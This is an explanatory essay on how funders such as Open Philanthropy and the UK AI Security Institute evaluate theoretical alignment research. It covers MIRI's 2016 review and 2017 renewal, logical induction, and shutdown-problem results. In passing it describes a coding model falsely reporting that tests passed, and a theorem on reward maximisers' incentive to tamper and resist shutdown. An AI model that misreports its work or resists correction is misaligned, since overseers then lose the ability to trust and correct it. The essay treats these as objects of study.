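# How funders judge conceptual and theoretical AI alignment research that has no empirical milestones

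## What conceptual alignment proposals are and why they are hard to judge

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that reliably do what their designers or users intend. *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a February 2026 release from the British science ministry (DSIT), similarly defines it as steering advanced systems to act as people intend, without harmful behaviour. One of the central questions in *Our priority research areas*, a list the government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) wrote for grant applicants, is how to design systems that do not attempt dangerous actions.

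Much alignment research is experimental. A team trains or prompts a model, counts how often it misbehaves, and tries to bring the count down. Conceptual alignment research instead produces definitions, arguments, theorems or problem statements. Its mathematical part is usually called theoretical research. A typical conceptual question, from *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), is how to tell an AI system to have a low impact on the world when its own memory chips are part of that world. A funder can ask an experimental team for a measured result by a set date, but can't ask for one on a question like this, so funders have had to find other grounds for deciding what to support.

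Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and turned to technical research in 2013. Their paper was the first agenda for agent foundations, the mathematical study of what goal-directed reasoners are and how to make them reliable. The name "agent foundations" came later, in a 2016 update to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). One question in the paper is about learning. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an idealised learner that sits outside its environment, sees one bit at a time and predicts the next, giving more weight to simpler hypotheses. A real machine sits inside the environment it is learning about, and can only consider worlds that contain it. Soares and Fallenstein asked how to state this machine's learning problem formally,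 and what "simpler" means over that narrower set of worlds.

MIRI calls the purpose of such work deconfusion, which means making a muddled question clear enough to reason about. Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 update our new research directions*, described it as getting to where one can think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He used infinity as an example. A ten-year-old who hears that 8 plus infinity is still infinity will want to subtract infinity from both sides, and the best mathematicians of 1700 were not much better off. Students today avoid this confusion because later mathematicians, including Georg Cantor, developed concepts that other people could learn. The open question Soares offered from alignment is what it means for a system to reason about the real world. He could not say exactly what separates a Go program, which reasons about a board, from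 an ancient hunter-gatherer, who believed in forest spirits but somehow reasoned about the world.

An empirical milestone, by contrast, is a checkable result on a real system, promised by a set date. For example, researchers might promise to change a coding assistant's training data so that, by the end of March, it falsely claims to have run tests half as often. Someone can run the assistant in April to check.

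### Two invented proposals

The following two proposals are invented, numbers included. Each asks for $120,000 over twelve months.

Invented proposal A comes from two engineers. In 12% of 1,000 trial tasks, a coding language model falsely reports that its tests passed. The engineers will change the training data to bring the rate below 4% within six months, then spend the other six testing whether the fix works on a second model.

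In invented proposal B, one mathematician wants to define what it means for an agent to accept correction. She will collect the existing definitions, show where they disagree, propose a better one, and prove that agents satisfying it can exist in some simple class of decision problems.

| | Invented proposal A | Invented proposal B |
|---|---|---|
| What a grantmaker can check at the start | The 12% baseline, by rerunning the trial; the compute budget; whether the engineers have trained models before | Whether existing definitions really conflict; the applicant's earlier papers; what referees think of the problem |
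| At six months | The new failure rate on the same tasks, against the promised 4% | A draft definition; a list of rejected definitions with reasons; perhaps a partial proof |
| At the end | Whether the lower rate holds on the second model and on new tasks | Whether the proof is valid; whether critics can construct an agent that fits the definition and still resists correction; whether other researchers use it |

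Proposal B resembles real research. Researchers call an agent that accepts correction "corrigible". Soares and Fallenstein singled out a toy version of the challenge of building one, the shutdown problem, which is to find preferences under which an agent shuts down when someone presses a button and has no incentive to cause or prevent the press. Open Philanthropy later put $75,000 into a contest for ideas on the problem, according to the grant entry in Longterm Wiki's *AI Alignment Awards*.

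The definition is still disputed after more than a decade. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) replaces the button with any request to shut down and limits the requirement to specified circumstances. It also drops the ban on causing a shutdown, on the grounds that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe may do well to encourage its own shutdown. That seems a reasonable change, but a grantee who had spent a year meeting the old definition exactly would have met a requirement that a later researcher regards as partly mistaken.

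The two proposals differ most in the six-month row of the table. If A's failure rate is still 12% at that point, the grantmaker knows something has gone wrong. If the mathematician has discarded four definitions and kept none, she may be stuck, or she may have done the most valuable part of the work. Soares and Fallenstein reported failures of this sort as findings. They argued that penalising manipulation, an obvious way to make an agent corrigible, looks doomed because a capable agent would get around whatever technical definition of "manipulation" the penalty used. Knowing this saves other people time, though it would look like little progress in a report.

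Grant procedures tend to fit A better. Under UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, written for a 2025 funding round, applicants listed up to five relevant past outputs and described their deliverables and timeline in at most 500 words. Assessors asked whether the proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team was likely to deliver. AISI paid monthly in arrears against milestone-based reports, and at the end staff checked whether the project had met all its agreed outcomes. The mathematician can write milestones too (a survey of definitions by month two, a draft by month six), but they would mostly show that she had been working. The guidance also describes a feasible plan as one with clearly defined objectives and expected outcomes. This is awkward for deconfusion, because an applicant who could define the objective clearly would already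 have done a good part of the job. As Nate Soares put it, "precisely naming a problem is half the battle". Even so, AISI invited proposals across its whole list of priority areas, which it ordered roughly from most theoretical to most empirical.

### Three questions for the evidence

A grantmaker who looks at either proposal needs to know whether success would matter, whether there is progress, and whether this person can do the work. The answers can easily differ. A brilliant mathematician can make steady progress on a problem that has no bearing on any AI system anyone will build, and people can work on an important problem that they have no chance of solving. When Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's work in 2016, it assessed how relevant the agenda was separately from how much MIRI had achieved on it.

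Whether success would matter depends on a theory of change, the stated chain of steps from a research result to lower risk. For agent foundations, the chain starts from a distrust of testing. Soares and Fallenstein cited an experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm was meant to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal, but instead turned the circuit board's tracks into a makeshift radio that picked up oscillations from nearby computers. No test on a simulated board would have shown this. They concluded that good behaviour in tests is not enough evidence when a system is far more capable than its testers, and that people would need to understand precisely what problem the system is supposed to solve and why this particular system should solve it.

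Soares and Fallenstein illustrated the first kind of understanding with chess. In 1950, Claude Shannon described ideal play as a backtracking search through a tree of moves. The full tree is far too large for any real computer to search, but his account gave later programmers the concepts to judge practical shortcuts. If corrigibility is like chess in this way, proposal B could matter a great deal. But Soares and Fallenstein granted that people cannot understand why a practical smarter-than-human system works until they can build one. So by their account, a funder had to decide before anyone could test the link in the chain that the funder would most like to test.

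The same question applies to Proposal A. A failure rate of 4% on 1,000 tasks describes only those tasks, and the engineers may only have taught the model to behave well on tasks that resemble the trial. The failure rate is an unusually clear measure of progress, but it does not show whether the work is important.

Whether the applicant can do the work seems the most ordinary of the three questions, and AISI's assessors looked at expertise and track record as any science funder would. It probably matters more for B because there is so little other evidence. A grantmaker who cannot tell whether a definition is good may rely on whether its author has produced good ones before, but this only helps if someone was able to judge those earlier definitions.

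### What a valid theorem settles

Mathematics seems to be an exception, because a competent reader can check a proof. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), for example, contains an impossibility theorem about agents that maximise the total of a single reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. In the decision problems it covers, the agent has a shutdown action, which gives no reward from then on, and a tampering action, which fixes every later reward at more than twice the highest ordinary reward. The theorem states that no such reward can make the agent satisfy all five corrigibility criteria from Soares and colleagues (2015) across the whole class of problems. Roughly, this is because a far-sighted maximiser has a strong incentive to tamper and little incentive to shut itself down.

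If the proof is correct, it is progress in the sense that it establishes something that was at best suspected before. But a funder wants to know whether the field has moved closer to agents that accept correction, and the proof alone cannot settle that. It assumes the five criteria, though *Revisiting the shutdown problem* sets several of them aside and rewrites others. It also assumes a certain kind of agent, and a reader has to decide separately whether future AI systems will resemble it.

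A second result shows how much depends on such choices. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes a way to turn nearly any goal into a corrigible version of itself without loss of performance. This appears compatible with the impossibility theorem, because Hudson's agents pursue their target myopically, without adding up rewards over the future, and "corrigible" there means allowing changes that arrive through designated channels. The two proofs can both be valid. Which is the bigger step depends on which definition is closer to what people need and which kind of agent they will actually have. Hudson also tested the method in small grid worlds and on language models through their prompts, and found corrigible behaviour. This is some evidence that the construction works outside the proof, but it leaves open whether the definition is the right one.

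Even when research produces a theorem, it can be hard for outsiders to judge how important the result is. MIRI (2018) listed several recent results for its donors, including Sam Eisenstat's proof that one of the basic problems behind MIRI's non-Bayesian tools for mathematical uncertainty had a Bayesian solution. MIRI considered the proof a relatively small gain in understanding. A sceptical funder could reasonably have taken it as a sign that the earlier tools had been less necessary than they seemed.

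Some theorists acknowledge this. Resolution, a nonprofit that launched in June 2026 to work on alignment theory alongside experiments, claimed in its founding announcement that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". But it also conceded that its proofs would concern toy models, so an empirical test could always add confidence, and suggested that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. If so, checking proofs does not test the part of the work where a theorist is most likely to go wrong.

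Nate Soares of MIRI wrote that outsiders would have to recognise deconfusion mostly through abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. He said MIRI's confidence rested on its researchers' own long-term models of which short-term achievements indicate progress. A funder who does not share those models has little basis for judging the work.

### Who funds the work and who does it

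Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025), is a large philanthropic funder that advises many donors. Its main backer is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) makes grants from pooled donations and has supported many independent alignment researchers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes largely from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, supports organisations in the same field. It and Coefficient Giving are both among the backers of FAR.AI, a safety laboratory (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026).

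The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British science ministry, awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in the first round of its international fund, according to its *The Alignment Project*, which also says a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely. OpenAI provided about £5.6 million of the money. It said in *Advancing independent research AI alignment* that it did so because today's dominant methods might fail to scale, in which case the field would need outsiders doing foundational and conceptual work.

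MIRI, the oldest of the research groups, has turned towards policy and public outreach. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a nonprofit that works on theoretical methods meant for neural networks. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center* records that Open Philanthropy gave it $1.25 million over two years in November 2022. Resolution is the newest group and by far the richest. In July 2026, its *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reported a $160 million grant. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) quotes Coefficient's chief executive, who called the grant the funder's biggest for technical AI safety so far. Of that sum, $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs, which a funder can count, rather than on proving theorems.

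### What evidence exists

Evidence on how funders judge this work comes from several sources. Experts have reviewed particular papers for funders, and some of those reviews are public. Funders publish criteria and sometimes explain individual decisions, although a published explanation may omit the deciding reason. Researchers have tested how well grant reviewers in other sciences agree and how well their scores predict later results, but it is unclear how much these findings apply to a field this small. Grant databases and staff counts show where money and people went, so they are the natural way to test the criticism that funders reward what is easy to measure.

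Citations, reviewers' scores and renewed grants are proxies for a grant's final impact, which is the harm it prevents AI systems from causing. Nobody can measure that harm, because many of those systems don't exist yet and nobody can observe what would have happened without the grant. A database can show that a funder moved its money from theory to experiments, but not which theorems researchers would have proved if it hadn't.

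## Expert review of finished papers: the case of MIRI in 2016 and 2017

One way to judge theorists is to ask experts to read their work. Open Philanthropy did this with MIRI in 2016, on an unusual scale, and published many of the experts' comments. MIRI was spending about $2 million a year, and Open Philanthropy was considering a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. After the review, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year. In 2017 it gave $3.75 million over three years, largely because one machine learning researcher thought very highly of a newer MIRI result.

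MIRI's research was hard to assess through expert review. MIRI worked outside mainstream academia and its problems often belonged to no particular subfield, so Open Philanthropy thought few people clearly had the background to evaluate the research.

### How the review worked

Nick Beckstead, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, led the investigation. MIRI sent five results from the previous eighteen months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy wanted to know what an additional hire would contribute, so it had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff. It also wanted to avoid older work that MIRI might have done with Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers.

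One of the five results was about how a computer system can reason reliably about programs like itself. The other four were about logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computing to check.

Four of the results had been written up. Christiano and three other technical advisers, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, divided these up so that two of them read each one in detail. Open Philanthropy also commissioned outside reviewers. It reported eight of them (seven computer science professors and one graduate student), as did Soares (2016) in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*. However, Open Philanthropy's counts for the individual papers add up to only seven (two reviewers each for three papers and one for the fourth), and it did not explain the difference.

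The outsiders and the advisers answered different questions. In an email that Soares published, Beckstead said the outsiders would judge whether the arguments were reasonable, how novel and difficult the results were, and how much they improved understanding of reasoning under deductive limitations. Only the advisers would judge whether the results were progress on MIRI's agenda and whether more results like them would reduce the risk from AI. The outsiders' opinions therefore bear on MIRI's technical ability, while Open Philanthropy's doubts about relevance came from the advisers, a much smaller group.

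That group included Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, who spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and especially its relevance to safer AI. He and Beckstead then met for a day with the advisers and Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, to discuss the work's quality and relevance.

No outsider saw the fifth result, logical induction. MIRI had not written it up when Open Philanthropy was commissioning reviews, and it asked the funder to keep the result confidential. MIRI presented it in person to Dewey and Christiano, who each wrote a review.

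### What the reviewers thought

Before the reviews came in, Beckstead asked Soares to predict how the outsiders would react to each paper. The table compares his forecasts with the outcome.

| Result | Reviewers | Soares's forecast for outsiders (bad / "meh" / good) | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 1 outsider, 2 advisers | 25% / 65% / 10% | Technically impressive; advisers doubted that it mattered for safety |
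| *Optimal Predictors* (draft) | 2 outsiders, 2 advisers | 40% / 35% / 25% | Very mixed |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 2 outsiders, 2 advisers | 20% / 60% / 20% | Competent, but reviewers saw little use for it |
| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | 2 outsiders, 2 advisers | 35% / 57% / 8% | A small result, with gaps in the proof |
| Logical induction (unwritten) | Dewey and Christiano | None | Open Philanthropy waited for a written version |

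Open Philanthropy reported that both groups found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive" overall. It summed up the advisers' discussion by comparing the reviewed work as a whole to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers thought a supervised student would have been substantially more productive. This is a harsh comparison for an institute with a staff of researchers, but it covers a handful of selected results, so it doesn't measure MIRI's total output in those eighteen months.

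Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) collects nine of the reviews, five by outsiders and four by advisers. The reviews show more clearly than the summary what the experts could and couldn't judge.

*Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, did best. It addresses a problem that would arise, for example, in an operating system that may rewrite its own code but must never overwrite a certain file. Before the system installs a new version of itself, it needs a proof that the new version is safe, and that version will later have to check its own successor. Gödel's incompleteness theorems make this difficult, because a consistent and sufficiently strong formal system cannot prove its own consistency, and so cannot prove in general that whatever an identical successor proves is true.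 Fallenstein and Kumar implemented a partial solution in HOL, a logic that proof-checking software uses. It lets a program trust a chain of successors of any chosen length, assuming that large enough infinite sets exist.

The outside reviewer of this paper estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. The reviewer also noted that Fallenstein and Kumar had not yet tried the method on an actual self-updating program, and apparently hadn't built a working proof checker inside the logic, which the application would need. One adviser called the paper the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it "less promising than usual" as safety research because they expected future agents to reason by heuristics and use logic only when it helps. The other adviser whose review was published was also sceptical, but thought the paper about as promising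 as other safety proposals. So although this paper scored highest for technical skill, it did not particularly strengthen the case that MIRI's work mattered.

*Inductive Coherence* proposed a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that respects the logical relations between them. For example, the probabilities of two incompatible statements never add up to more than 1. One outside reviewer thought the theorems seemed correct but doubted that these were the right properties to aim for. The algorithm's running time grew double-exponentially, and the reviewer suspected that nobody could compute how close an early answer was to the final one. The other outside reviewer asked for natural examples in which the method gave sensible probabilities and older methods did not.

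An adviser objected to the same paper on safety grounds. Its guarantee covered what a system would eventually believe, so the system could be certain today of something it had not proved, as long as it would correct this later with more computing. The adviser preferred research such as double Q-learning, which corrects a popular learning algorithm's known tendency to be over-optimistic. But they thought it "very possible" that they had misunderstood the result and misjudged it.

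The two outsiders who read the paper on unbounded delays disagreed about facts. The paper is about a forecaster who predicts the results of longer and longer computations, so each answer takes longer to arrive. If the delays grow exponentially, only a handful of answers have come back after a thousand predictions, and no method is guaranteed to do about as well as the best expert in a given set. Scott Garrabrant, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor showed that a method can still succeed in a limited sense if one of the experts is already making the best possible predictions.

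One reviewer thought an expert could replicate the result in a couple of weeks and would need a month or two to write a correct proof. The other thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results "in a day or two". This second reviewer believed nobody else had studied unbounded delays, but the first cited a 2013 theorem that covered some of them and listed much other research on delayed feedback.

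The first reviewer also found errors in the proof of a lemma that the main theorem depended on, and concluded that the results had not been shown to be valid, though the proof could probably be repaired. The second found the proofs too loose but didn't identify these errors. Each paper had at most two outside readers, too few to tell an unusual opinion from a typical one, though an error in a proof counts even if only one reader finds it.

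On relevance, Open Philanthropy wrote that its advisers generally did not believe that solving the problems on MIRI's agenda would be crucial for reducing AI risk. Some thought solutions would help but be hard to reach. There was a strong consensus that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led within 20 years to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Dewey explained his own doubts in a 2017 essay.

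This consensus was partly a forecast about AI, so even a careful reading of the papers could not have tested it. The four advisers were also not independent of one another. MIRI (2016) noted when announcing the grant that all four had recently co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a machine learning research agenda, and that Open Philanthropy had expressed interest in funding related work. The advisers may have chosen that agenda because they had already considered theory and found it less promising, in which case their scepticism was well informed. But because they had just agreed on a different approach, their shared scepticism is weaker evidence than if each had reached it separately.

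### MIRI's forecasts and replies

Soares had predicted the general reaction well. He expected most outsiders to say that the mathematics was correct but perhaps not hard, and that they didn't quite see what problem it solved. He was less accurate on the details. He gave the HOL paper only a 10% chance of a good reception, but it did best. He also wrote that he would be "quite surprised" if anyone called the delays result incorrect.

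In his replies Soares conceded that this proof was "a bit lax", and Jessica Taylor posted clarifications that supplied the missing steps. The same reviewer had also asked why the paper ignored the simplest standard method, which averages the experts' predictions and gives more weight to experts who have done well. Soares answered that the paper contained an example designed to defeat that method. In it, a coin flip can decide a long run of identical outcomes, and the answers arrive only when the run is over. An expert who always predicts 1 then looks excellent after a run of 1s, and the average follows that expert for no good reason. The reviewer had found a real flaw in the proof but apparently missed the purpose of the example. A funder who reads only the review would learn about the flaw, but would also think the paper had overlooked an obvious alternative.

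Soares's main defence was that neither *Inductive Coherence* nor the delays paper was particularly compelling by itself. The first gave a way to respect logical relations between statements, and the second a way to learn from statistical patterns, but MIRI found that the simple methods for doing each were hard to combine. He thought this conflict had led to logical induction. MIRI acknowledged that the reviews were "generally negative" and that most of the criticisms were reasonable, but it remained more confident than the reviewers that the two papers had been steps in the right direction. It suggested that if reviewers could not see this, either MIRI had explained the work badly or the importance of the results was inherently hard to assess from the papers alone.

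Soares and the reviewers also applied different standards. The reviewers considered an algorithm useless if its running time grew doubly exponentially. Soares replied that the existing mathematical models of ideal learning could not run on any computer, so here "doubly exponential" mainly meant "computable", which he counted as progress. He agreed with the advisers that practical advanced AI would almost certainly not be built on logic. He thought their real disagreements were about how hard it would be to align a very capable system without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and whether basic research could change which kind of AI came first. Reviews of individual papers could hardly settle either question.

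Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, had gone further in an email that he wrote before the review and that Soares included with his comments. Yudkowsky expected the techniques that eventually make AI safe to have cores so simple that a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for years would think they could have found them too. He took a hard-looking MIRI proof as a sign that its researchers were "flailing around" in a subject they did not yet understand.

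Yudkowsky has a point, since clear concepts often look obvious afterwards and the difficulty of a proof is a poor measure of how much confusion it removes. But his view makes it very difficult for a review to count against MIRI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts would call excellent conceptual work unimpressive 80% of the time and mediocre work unimpressive 90% of the time. If a funder initially thinks the work is equally likely to be excellent or mediocre, a verdict of "unimpressive" should lower the chance that it is excellent only from 50% to about 47%. The funder would need some other way to tell the two apart. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that MIRI had predicted that reviewers would be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, but wrote that it saw no compelling alternative beyond the long conversations it was already having with MIRI and other safety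 researchers.

Soares was more optimistic about a paper on the "grain of truth" problem in game theory. He gave it at least a 40% chance of a good reception from outsiders, more than any of the papers in the table. He told Beckstead that his own list of five included this paper, and that he had counted *Inductive Coherence* and the delays paper as a single result. Open Philanthropy's five did not include the grain of truth paper, so the outsiders did not read it. They also did not read the work on logical induction, which MIRI considered better than its older work.

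This weakens the verdict on MIRI's technical ability, but only a little. MIRI itself had put forward the other papers as noteworthy, and they included its recent work on a central problem. If the reviewers found that work unimpressive, a funder had learned something about MIRI, even if it had not seen MIRI's best work.

One adviser's review suggests that the reviews depended a lot on conversation. After talking to the other reviewers, the adviser added a long note on a connection between logical uncertainty and the problem of keeping AI systems reliable when their data change. They had not appreciated this connection from reading the delays paper alone. They still rated the paper poorly, but thought the general approach was worth exploring.

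### Why Open Philanthropy gave $500,000

Open Philanthropy turned down the larger grant mainly because it thought MIRI had made limited progress on an agenda with limited potential to reduce risk. It also worried that MIRI had little contact with mainstream academia and little experience with machine learning. Another worry was that MIRI's communication style had made some AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem.

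Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI half a million dollars, partly because it was uncertain about its own assessment. Christiano had thought about the relevant topics for longer than the other advisers, and he tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy thought this might be because he understood the problem better. But people who find an approach promising may also spend longer on it, in which case his optimism would be weaker evidence of its value. Support would also matter a great deal if MIRI's research turned out to be better than it looked, since few other funders were likely to provide it.

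Open Philanthropy's other reasons for funding MIRI had little to do with the reviewed papers. It wanted more people, and more kinds of people, working on AI risk. It also wanted to recognise MIRI's early writing on how to give AI systems the right values, which went back to at least 2001. MIRI had helped two organisations that Open Philanthropy was already funding, and some MIRI researchers had started on a new agenda closer to machine learning. MIRI's senior staff had also spent a lot of time on the review, and Open Philanthropy felt it owed them something in return.

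The amount was a compromise. Open Philanthropy thought one could argue for anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose the figure it felt would "most accurately signal" its attitude. The grant was similar in size to what it expected to give its better academic grantees, but Open Philanthropy added that this did not mean MIRI's research alone was worth as much as theirs. Because the grant was only partly a judgement on the theory, we can't infer from its size what Open Philanthropy thought the theory was worth.

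Open Philanthropy also told MIRI that there was a strong chance of another grant after a year. After two years, it would probably want a "stronger and easier-to-evaluate" case for the relevance of the theory, impressive results from the machine learning agenda, or some new benefit of another kind. This gave MIRI reason to make its work easier to judge as well as better.

### How logical induction works

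Less than a week after announcing the grant, MIRI released the written version of the fifth result. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) described an algorithm that learns to assign probabilities that respect any logical or statistical pattern a computer can describe reasonably quickly.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) addresses a gap in ordinary probability theory, which cannot describe the uncertainty of someone who knows the rules of arithmetic but has not had time to work out all their consequences. For example, most people would give the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7 a probability of about 10%, but the paper explains that ordinary probability theory does not permit this. If the claim is true, it follows from any other truth of arithmetic, including 1 + 1 = 2. When A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A, so a perfect reasoner would have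 to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without doing any calculation.

Garrabrant and his co-authors treated such a person's beliefs as prices in a market. The definition, which Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, set out in shorter form, has five parts:

1. A slow theorem prover works in the background. By day *n* it has proved a finite set of statements, and the set grows over time.
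2. Each day the reasoner gives every statement a price between 0 and 1. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 0.5 means that the reasoner will buy or sell shares at 50 cents.
3. A trader is a rule that looks at each day's prices and decides what to buy and sell. The trader is efficient if a computer can work out the rule for day *n* in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³.
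4. To value a trader's holdings on a given day, one considers every way of labelling statements true or false that is consistent with what the theorem prover has shown so far. A trader exploits the market if, over time, the possible value of its holdings has no upper limit but does have a lower one. It can win any amount while risking only a fixed sum.
5. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits its prices.

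For example, suppose a program takes a number and returns a single digit, and the theorem prover has already shown that it never returns two different digits for the same number. Nobody has yet had time to run it on 7. The reasoner prices "the program returns 0 on input 7" and "the program returns 1 on input 7" at 70 cents each. A trader can sell one share of each for $1.40 in total. At most one of the statements is true, so the trader will owe at most $1 and make at least 40 cents whatever the program does. If the reasoner makes the same mistake on inputs 8, 9, 10 and so on, the trader can repeat this every day. After 100 days it is at least $40 ahead, and there is no limit to what it can win. A logical inductor therefore cannot keep pricing the statements this way. It has to learn, without running the program, that the two prices should add up to no more than about $1.

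The same reasoning applies to statistical patterns. Suppose the reasoner always prices a share in "this digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents when the digit is too far along to calculate quickly. A trader can sell a share, wait until the theorem prover settles that digit, then sell another. If sevens turn up a tenth of the time, the trader makes 20 cents a share on average. To stop this, the reasoner has to lower its price towards 10 cents.

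*Inductive Coherence* and the delays paper had each provided one of these two abilities. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that, for any theorem prover of this kind, some computable reasoner satisfies the new definition and so has both abilities. They also listed twelve properties that earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner about mathematics. They had designed logical inductors to have two of these, computability and resistance to exploitation, and the other ten followed. For example, a price can't swing between 40 and 60 cents forever, because a trader could keep buying at 40 and selling at 60.

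Logical induction did not answer the reviewers' practical objections, though. The definition only forbids unlimited losses, so a reasoner can price a false statement at 90 cents for a million days and still be a logical inductor, as long as the losses eventually stop. Garrabrant and colleagues admitted that they had only poor bounds on how soon the guarantees take effect, and called the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The adviser who had criticized *Inductive Coherence* for describing only what a system would eventually believe could have made the same criticism of logical induction.

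The new result was theoretically stronger. That adviser had written that the value of such work would have to rest on conceptual insight, and had not expected much. A single short definition that implies so many desirable properties is much better evidence of insight than an algorithm built to have one of them. Some outsiders noticed the result, including Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, who in *Stuff That's Happened* called it a "major" paper on a question his readers had raised repeatedly. Before the review, Soares had named him as someone who would probably be at least a little excited to see the two earlier papers together.

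### The renewal in 2017

Open Philanthropy made its next grant sooner than it had expected. The grant was $1.25 million a year for three years, a little less per year than the one Open Philanthropy had turned down in 2016, but more in total. Open Philanthropy aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

One of the two main reasons Open Philanthropy gave was that it had by then made several more grants in the field, so a large grant to MIRI would no longer look like such a strong endorsement. This reason had nothing to do with the quality of MIRI's research.

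The other reason was a very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy did not name the reviewer, but described a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and whom both the machine learning community generally and at least one of its own close advisers considered outstanding. It had not previously found anyone who fit this description similarly well and was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It said that it would not usually make such a grant on this basis alone, but that the review added significantly to the case it had made in 2016.

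After the review, Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of the value of MIRI's research, based on the balance of its advisers' opinions and arguments. But it thought the claim that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable" had become more robust. By that standard, a funder can reasonably give one enthusiastic reader more weight than several bored ones. If it expects most theoretical work to come to nothing and a little of it to be extremely important, it will want to know whether any well-qualified person thinks the work is promising, and an average of everybody's scores would hide this.

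But mediocre research can also meet this standard by chance, because a funder that keeps consulting experts will probably find an admirer eventually. Open Philanthropy didn't say how many other experts had read the same paper and been unmoved, which affects how much weight the admirer's opinion deserves. It also trusted the reviewer partly because one of its advisers did. The reviewer was outstanding in machine learning, while logical induction belongs mostly to logic and probability theory. That background may have helped more with judging whether the result could matter to future AI systems than with judging its technical quality. Open Philanthropy had been most troubled by the first question in 2016, but its explanation of the renewal emphasised the technical quality of MIRI's work.

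The 2016 and 2017 reviews covered different work and came from different reviewers. The 2016 outsiders had never seen logical induction, while the 2017 reviewer was judging a finished paper that MIRI thought much better than the earlier ones. It is therefore impossible to tell from the two reviews whether the work or the choice of reviewer made the difference. Open Philanthropy could have found out fairly easily by sending the finished paper to the 2016 reviewers with the same questions.

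## Requiring a path from theory to machine learning systems

In his 2017 essay, Dewey detailed his doubts about the relevance of MIRI's theory. In later calls for proposals, funders responded to similar doubts by requiring theorists to explain how their results would apply to the machine learning systems people actually build. How much research this requirement excludes depends on what explanations a funder will accept.

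### Dewey's argument

Dewey wrote about "highly reliable agent design", MIRI's name for a central part of agent foundations. He understood it as an attempt to describe completely, and from satisfying principles, how a system should reason and make decisions, leaving efficiency aside. Logical uncertainty is one of its topics. Another is how an agent should decide when it may be dealing with copies of itself, or with others who can predict what it will do. After many conversations with MIRI, the most convincing case for the research that Dewey could write down went roughly like this:

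1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and with many plausible systems people won't be able to intervene once the system is capable enough.
2. Designers who have no satisfying account of how a system should reason and decide will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes in the design are likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Designers should therefore start by working out such an account.

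The argument doesn't depend on the theory preventing any particular failure. Dewey compared it to the case for basic science, which has often uncovered important truths that nobody could have predicted, as Maxwell's and Turing's work did.

He agreed that some plausible design mistakes would be catastrophic, and that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying in most of the ways MIRI said. He also thought people should be very worried about an advanced system unless they had a description of it that made them confident in its behaviour. But he doubted that MIRI's research would produce one.

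Dewey's main reason was that he could find no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. The closest thing to MIRI's research was AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that uses Solomonoff's learner to choose its actions. Two very accomplished machine learning researchers told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, but MIRI was claiming much more than that for its own theory. Dewey expected that if such theories were going to apply to advanced AI, some of them would already apply to current AI, especially if the two kinds of AI turned out to be similar.

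Dewey also suspected that a correct theory might not transfer to machine learning systems. An ideal reasoner needs too much computing power, so engineers would have to approximate it, and the approximation could lose the properties that made the ideal attractive. Dewey said he had not gathered evidence on this. The theory's concepts might also fit real systems poorly. One can in principle describe a neural network that predicts its next input as a rough version of Solomonoff's learner, but the description may not help anyone understand how the network works or when it will fail.

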